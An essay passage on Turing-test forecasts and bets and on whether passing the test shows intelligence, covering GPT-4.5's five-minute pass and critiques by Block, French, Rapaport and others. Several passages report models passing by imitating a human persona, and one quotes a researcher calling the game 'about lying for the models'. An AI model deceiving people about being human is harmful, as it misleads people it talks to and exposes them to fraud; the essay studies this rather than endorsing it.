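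Nothing that happened to language models in that year explains such a fall. Traders may have concluded that nobody would run a test good enough to settle the market, although its wording requires only that a capable system exist. Meanwhile, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for "general AI" earlier, from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 in October. Such a system must pass a two-hour adversarial test with images and audio as well as text, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question. The 2046 figure therefore deserves little weight.

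### The silver medal dispute

Another Metaculus question concerns "weakly general AI". About 1,800 people have forecast when a single system will pass the kind of Turing test that was required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to (the Winograd Schema Challenge), score well on the SAT, and learn to play a classic Atari game.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median date was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042 and, about a year later, to January 2026. That last date has passed, and by October 2026 the median was 3 September 2027. The early forecasts seem to have been far too pessimistic, though the January 2026 forecast was a little too optimistic.

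On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote on X that AI had already met three of the four conditions. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the pronoun condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition, which left only the Atari game.

GPT-4.5 is a later model from the same company as GPT-3 and GPT-4 and could presumably have done what they did, so it matters little that Mollick named three systems when the question requires one. Whether GPT-4.5 met the silver condition is harder to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this the most difficult of the four conditions, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail.

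To win the medal, a program had to fool half the judges, but the contest's time limit changed over the years. GPT-4.5 would very probably have won under the five-minute limit of 2008 and 2009, which Jones and Bergen also used. It has not been tested in anything like the 25-minute games held from 2010, and the nearest evidence is GPT-5's narrower success in fifteen-minute games. Mollick is therefore right if any year's rules count, but the condition remains untested under the later rules.

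The Loebner Prize can't settle whether the milestone came early or late, because the contest ended in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* opened in 2021, attracted only five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous". Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters and had closed at 60% by December 2024, a few months before the GPT-4.5 results came out. Whether those forecasters were right depends on whether a five-minute conversation is long enough for the test.

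Others on the site may not have regarded the silver test as passed. In October 2025, 41 forecasters expected AGI to arrive 1.33 years after a silver pass. Subtracting that from the median forecast of November 2030 for general AI puts the silver pass in mid-2029 rather than March 2025. This is weak evidence because the two groups of forecasters overlap only partly.

### Tasks instead of conversation

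After Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, Gary Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet that left out the Turing test altogether. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, list five tasks that Marcus drew up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis:

- following a film and explaining the characters' conflicts and motives
- answering questions about a novel that go beyond its literal text
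- cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check

Musk would have won if AI had managed any three of the tasks by 2029. Wadhwa matched the stake, other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Musk never replied. Marcus writes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk also ignored two later offers of $1 million on other forecasts.

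Tasks like these partly avoid the problem that has made the dates in this section hard to judge. A machine can't write 10,000 lines of working code by playing a teenager who doesn't try very hard, and it doesn't have to hide what it knows. But the list also has loose terms, such as "competent" and "reliably", so Marcus and Musk would have needed a referee too. A bet on these tasks also wouldn't test whether a machine can pass as human, which is what Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about.

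### Early, late or unsettled

Rob Toews predicted in Forbes that an AI would pass a Turing test for speech in 2025. The creator of the Manifold market *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* promised to resolve it according to Toews's own assessment. Traders still put the chance at 76% in November, but the market resolved to "no" on 15 December.

In the table, "early" means the milestone came before the forecast date, and "late" means it came after that date or the date passed without it.

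| Forecast | Date | Version of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000 | Five minutes, judges wrong at least 30% of the time | Late by 14 to 25 years |
| Turing, 1952 | 2052 or later | No questions barred | Unsettled |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | 2020 to 2070 | Not specified | Short test within the range |
| Kurzweil, 1999 to 2024 | 2029 | Rigorous, two hours in the bet | Unsettled (short test four years early) |
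| Baum and colleagues' respondents, 2009 | Median 2040 | One hour, for those who asked | Unsettled (short test 15 years early) |
| Metaculus, silver test | By 2026, 60% | Fool half the judges, length unclear | Disputed |
| Metaculus forecasters in The Decoder | January 2026 | Silver test plus three other tasks | Late |
| Toews | 2025 | Speech | Late |
| Metaculus, long test | Median May 2029 | Two hours, expert judges | Unsettled |
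| Barnett's question | By end of 2029, 85% | The Kapor-Kurzweil bet | Unsettled |
| Manifold | By end of 2029, 52% to 60% | The Kapor-Kurzweil bet | Unsettled |

Machines passed the short test later than Turing predicted, but earlier than nearly everyone who later gave a single date expected. If a machine passes a two-hour test before the end of 2029, Kurzweil will be right, and the pass will come more than ten years before the median date experts gave in 2009. If no machine passes by then, Kurzweil will have been too optimistic, but the experts' date will still be a decade away.

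## Does passing show what Turing and the bettors thought it would?

Forecasters cared about the Turing test because they expected a machine that passed it to be intelligent. Turing proposed the test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", and according to the rules of the Kapor-Kurzweil bet, he intended it to determine whether a machine had human-level intelligence. In 2025 GPT-4.5 did better than real people in a five-minute version of the test, yet many researchers who accept that result deny that the model was as intelligent as a person. Whether that denial is justified depends on what passing the test is evidence of.

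### The argument from open questions

Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". From there, the argument that a machine which passes must be intelligent goes roughly like this:

1. A judge can test almost any mental ability by asking questions.
2. The judges in this test did ask about a wide range of abilities.
3. A machine that lacked one of those abilities would have given itself away.
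4. So the machine has nearly all of them, and anything that has them is intelligent.

Short, chatty tests don't satisfy the second premise. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the judge typically sent each player about four messages, most of them friendly.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the argument in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) by proposing a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all this almost certainly offers thousands of other things, so a quick test can replace a long one. But a small town that knew the list, he noted, could pass by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. Turing's test is harder to cheat because nobody knows the questions in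 advance. When nearly every judge makes small talk, though, the questions are easy to guess, and a persona prompt can prepare the model for them.

Suppose a machine can handle nine subjects in ten as well as a person. A judge who asked four questions on randomly chosen subjects would miss its weak subjects 66% of the time (0.9⁴), while a judge who asked 90 would miss them only about once in 13,000 tests. But a judge who asked all 90 questions about the weekend would learn little more than one who asked four, so a longer conversation helps only if the judge changes the subject.

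The foil matters too, because if a bored student answers a hard question with "no idea", the machine can safely do the same.

The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* says that passing the test is good evidence of intelligence, but not of consciousness or the capacity to feel pain.

### Are people too easy to fool?

In October 2025, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at the Royal Society to mark 75 years since Turing's paper. According to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, they agreed it was time to retire the test, mainly because people are too ready to believe that a machine is intelligent. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Others cited ELIZA, a 1960s program that users confided in. The philosopher Peter Millican said it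 had proved much easier to deceive people than anyone expected, which somewhat undermines the test.

But ELIZA's users were not trying to work out whether it was a machine. In three-party tests, most judges recognised ELIZA as the machine, and nearly all the New Zealand judges identified GPT-4-Turbo. People are much harder to fool when they know that one of the players is a machine. Hall's objection applies better to GPT-4.5, which apparently won partly because judges were wrong about how a machine writes.

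Rapaport thinks language models have passed the test with "credulous" judges but not with "incredulous" ones. A credulous judge is an ordinary person having a friendly conversation, who can't tell the machine from a human or isn't interested in trying. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes aggressively and compares the machine with an ideally intelligent person. Rapaport compares the test to a television cooking contest, in which the winner depends partly on the judges' tastes. Turing made a similar point in 1948, when he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training".

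Rapaport lists eighteen things an expert should look for, among them planning, memory, concern for truth and a model of the world. He holds that only a system's output matters to the verdict, yet he marks language models down for lacking modules for reasoning and for revising beliefs, which no judge could check for by reading messages. Some entries are also out of date, as he expected might happen. He wrote in January 2026 that language models only react and cannot carry out plans of their own, but AI agents now complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

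An expert can also set the standard too high by comparing the machine with an ideally intelligent person. Turing's test doesn't set that standard, and many real people would not meet it.

Rapaport's main conclusion, which holds whoever is right about the test, is that people need to learn to check what these systems produce. He thinks people will treat the systems as intelligent whatever philosophers decide. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged two people with the same name, describing one man who was both a comedian and a professor of science policy.

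### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that sensible conversation doesn't prove intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. This machine could talk sensibly about anything, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

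The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a judge can choose from a million sensible messages at each turn, the machine needs about (10⁶)⁴ = 10²⁴ stored replies to answer four messages. To answer fourteen, it needs about 10⁸⁴, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Shieber used this kind of reasoning in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) to argue that a judge can rule out a stored table by talking for long enough.

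The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects this reply in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that the size of the table does not matter, because Block only needed to show that an unintelligent system could in principle give the right answers. He adds that language models are proof that such a system can be much smaller than the universe.

He is right that Block's example shows intelligence can't be *defined* as the ability to pass. But in his remark about language models, he assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. They are certainly not lookup tables like Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of about 405 billion numbers, so a table for just four messages would have to fit more than two trillion replies into each number. The model must be working out its answers somehow, though that doesn't settle whether the process counts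 as thinking.

Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. In a grocery shop, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that many people had spent years making imitation apples, and that the shop might stock them, you would look more closely. He argues that it is similarly reasonable to demand more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person who behaves identically, because we know that engineers built the machine to produce that behaviour. This seems right, and it is a reason to question the machine harder, though not to ignore its answers.

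Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give an example of similar answers produced by different processes in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdict but used different criteria. People lost confidence when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to remain confident. This supports Block's general point, but it also supports the Turing test, because the difference showed in what the models wrote. A judge who asked both players how sure they were might have spotted the machine.

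### Seagulls, teddy bears and theorems

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. Two philosophers there decide that a machine can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar, a test that aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail.

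French also explained how a judge could catch an intelligent machine that had not lived a human life. The judge first surveys people on how well "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star or a child's teddy bear, then asks both players and sees whose ratings match the survey. Most people will agree that the name suits the bear better, though they may find it hard to explain why. Kapor argued that a machine cannot learn human experience from books, but his argument lacked questions like these.

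Subcognitive questions may no longer distinguish machines from people. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney showed that a simple program could answer some of them by counting how often words appear near each other on the web, and language models learn such associations far more thoroughly. No published test of a recent model seems to have used these questions on a large scale.

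French's objection is that the test is unfairly hard, but defenders can reply that passing was only ever meant to be sufficient for intelligence, not necessary. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reads Turing as saying that a machine may think quite differently from a person and fail, but one that reliably passes counts as intelligent. Similarly, even if only seagulls and excellent imitation seagulls can pass the seagull test, anything that passes it can fly.

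This reply doesn't work against the newer version of the objection. In UC San Diego's announcement of the PNAS results, Ben Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not through the mathematical and logical skill he thinks Turing had in mind. If a machine can pass a short test through its tone and typing errors, passing that test is not sufficient for intelligence either.

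GPT-4.5 also did not learn to pass in the way Turing hoped. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes his "child machines", which people would raise like children and would naturally learn to deceive an observer. GPT-4.5 was trained on a great deal of human writing, but the researchers told it what sort of person to imitate.

Seeming human is now a separate ability from solving hard problems. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions to difficult tasks. Very few people could have proved it. Yet GPT-4.5 failed the chat test without a persona prompt, while LLaMa-3.1-405B, which has produced no comparable proof, passed with one.

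These were different models, and the one that proved the conjecture might do very well in a Turing test with suitable instructions. But nobody would need the test to decide whether it could reason about mathematics. Turing's judge asked for sums and chess moves to find out what the machine could do, whereas today a brilliant answer would make a judge suspect that it came from a machine.

### Fluency and the Nature article

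Melanie Mitchell, who studies artificial intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, compares conversation to chess in *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence* (Science, 2024). Engineers built a chess champion that could do nothing else, though many people had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play at the highest level. Mitchell suggests that fluent language also needs less general intelligence than people expected. She had told Communications of the ACM that people take the idea of the test "too literally".

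The comparison is good but not exact. Unlike a chess program, a language model can discuss chess, cookery and contract law, and a judge can explore how well it understands each. Mitchell's argument is therefore stronger against the short test than the long one.

Rejecting the test because chatbots pass it can be circular. The New York Review of Books describes people who reason that chatbots have passed the test, that chatbots clearly lack human-like intelligence, and that the test must therefore be unreliable. This reasoning works only if they have other evidence that chatbots lack such intelligence. Otherwise, each pass would count against the test, and no machine could ever demonstrate intelligence by passing.

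In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks drew the opposite conclusion in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. (Leon Bergen is not the Ben Bergen of the PNAS study.) They argue that we judge whether other people understand by how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. In their view, no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.

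Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest, "Turing-test level", requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires achievements such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. The Turing test therefore contributes the least to the argument, although one commenter on Daily Nous complained that the argument depends crucially on it. The mathematical results since February have considerably strengthened the evidence at the upper levels.

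The article's weak point is its definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. When critics object that language models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues answer that requiring one would be biased, since we would call a disembodied alien intelligent. But Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that controlling a body is one of the things human minds do, so the alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence".

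Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that systems can pass a Turing test by exploiting surface cues and gullible judges. Their example is Eugene Goostman, whose pass few experts accepted. They had a stronger point when they said that models still relied on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. They also dismissed AI proofs of open mathematical problems as mostly a rapid recombination of known techniques, but that argument is now out of date. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof of the conjecture introduces a completely new construction.

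Turing had expected such claims to go uncontradicted by 2000. Chen and colleagues met with contradiction on the day they published.

### Should researchers retire the test?

The Royal Society meeting was one of several calls to move on from the test. That month, Nature published a news article by Elizabeth Gibney headlined "AI language models killed the Turing test". Briefly's summary of the same name gives the argument that AGI is an ambiguous goal, that a focus on imitation limits people's ideas about what AI should be, and that researchers would do better to test safety and specific useful abilities. Speakers at a Cambridge conference for the same anniversary called the original test outdated and limiting, according to King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* (2025). CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August 2026 article in Science which argued that researchers should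 stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human.

Some of these critics argue that passing doesn't show intelligence. Others think imitation is a bad goal for the field, which could be true even if passing did show intelligence. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, notes that reports of programs passing have had relatively little effect on AI research, although nearly every textbook discusses the test.

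Turing may not have meant the test to be permanent either. At the Royal Society, the literary scholar Sarah Dillon cited Turing's student Robin Gandy, who recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with relish, as propaganda for computing. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life and that this paper's should be short.

Temtsin and colleagues, including the Turing scholar Diane Proudfoot, defend the test on three grounds. They argue that nobody can legitimately dismiss it until experimenters have faithfully followed Turing's instructions. They think it could help decide whether a system counts as AGI, which matters financially because Microsoft and OpenAI have disagreed over the term's meaning in a $13 billion contract. They also propose it as a warning sign that a chatbot can take advantage of people.

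The call for faithful experiments is a fair response to critics who rely on five-minute results, but no experiment could answer Block or French, who object to the reasoning behind the test rather than the procedure. The suggestion about contracts is risky because GPT-4.5 failed with one set of instructions and passed with another, so a company could change whether its model counted as AGI by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

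The case for using the test to measure deception is much better, because seeming human is the ability that matters to a fraudster. Gullible judges are no longer a flaw in this use, provided they resemble likely victims. Cameron Jones says in UC San Diego's announcement that the game is "about lying for the models" and that they seem to be very good at it.

### Who moved the goalposts?

In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer claims that AI already has humanlike intelligence. He says that most people from 1995 would agree if they could see today's systems, but that people change the standard every time AI improves.

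Many people in 1995 might indeed be amazed, but the main objections to the test were already in print by then. Block published his in 1981, French in 1990 and Shieber in 1994, and none of them needed to change position when GPT-4.5 passed.

Some people had already asked for a longer or harder test, including Kapor and Kurzweil in 2002 and Marcus in 2022. They are not changing their standard if they now say that five minutes of small talk is not enough.

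Some people changed their minds about the test, though often before the result. The computer scientist Hector Levesque told Bawagan (2021), in *The Turing Test 2.0*, that when he started out in the late 1970s, he and his colleagues thought their work would be done once a machine could pass. By 2014 he was arguing that the test rewards "cheap tricks". Language models cannot have prompted this, because none could yet hold a convincing conversation. Kurzweil had also begun to play down the test by 2024, and as an optimist about AI he had no motive to deny machines credit.

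Headline writers also gave up on the test early. Nature's *ChatGPT broke the Turing test* (2023) announced a race for new ways to assess AI almost two years before any language model passed a controlled three-party test.

Ben Bergen openly changed his interpretation after seeing the results. He thinks the way the models passed "forces us to rethink what it measures". That is reasonable, since he had learned how they won. It would be harder to defend someone who accepted a five-minute chat as proof of intelligence until a machine succeeded, then rejected it because people are gullible, which was already clear from ELIZA in the 1960s. Some people have surely made that switch, but it is difficult to find a prominent critic whose published statements show it.

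Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue instead that enthusiasts have weakened the meaning of AGI, from its original sense of flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations to high scores on standard tests or the ability to do a large share of paid work. This criticism partly applies to Chen and colleagues, who leave out bodily skills and independent goals that some earlier definitions would have included. But they still require much more than passing the Turing test.

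If a machine passed two hours of varied questioning by experts, critics who have objected only that the games were too short and the judges too friendly would have to accept the result or find a new objection. Block could still ask how the machine produced its answers, and French could still call the test parochial.
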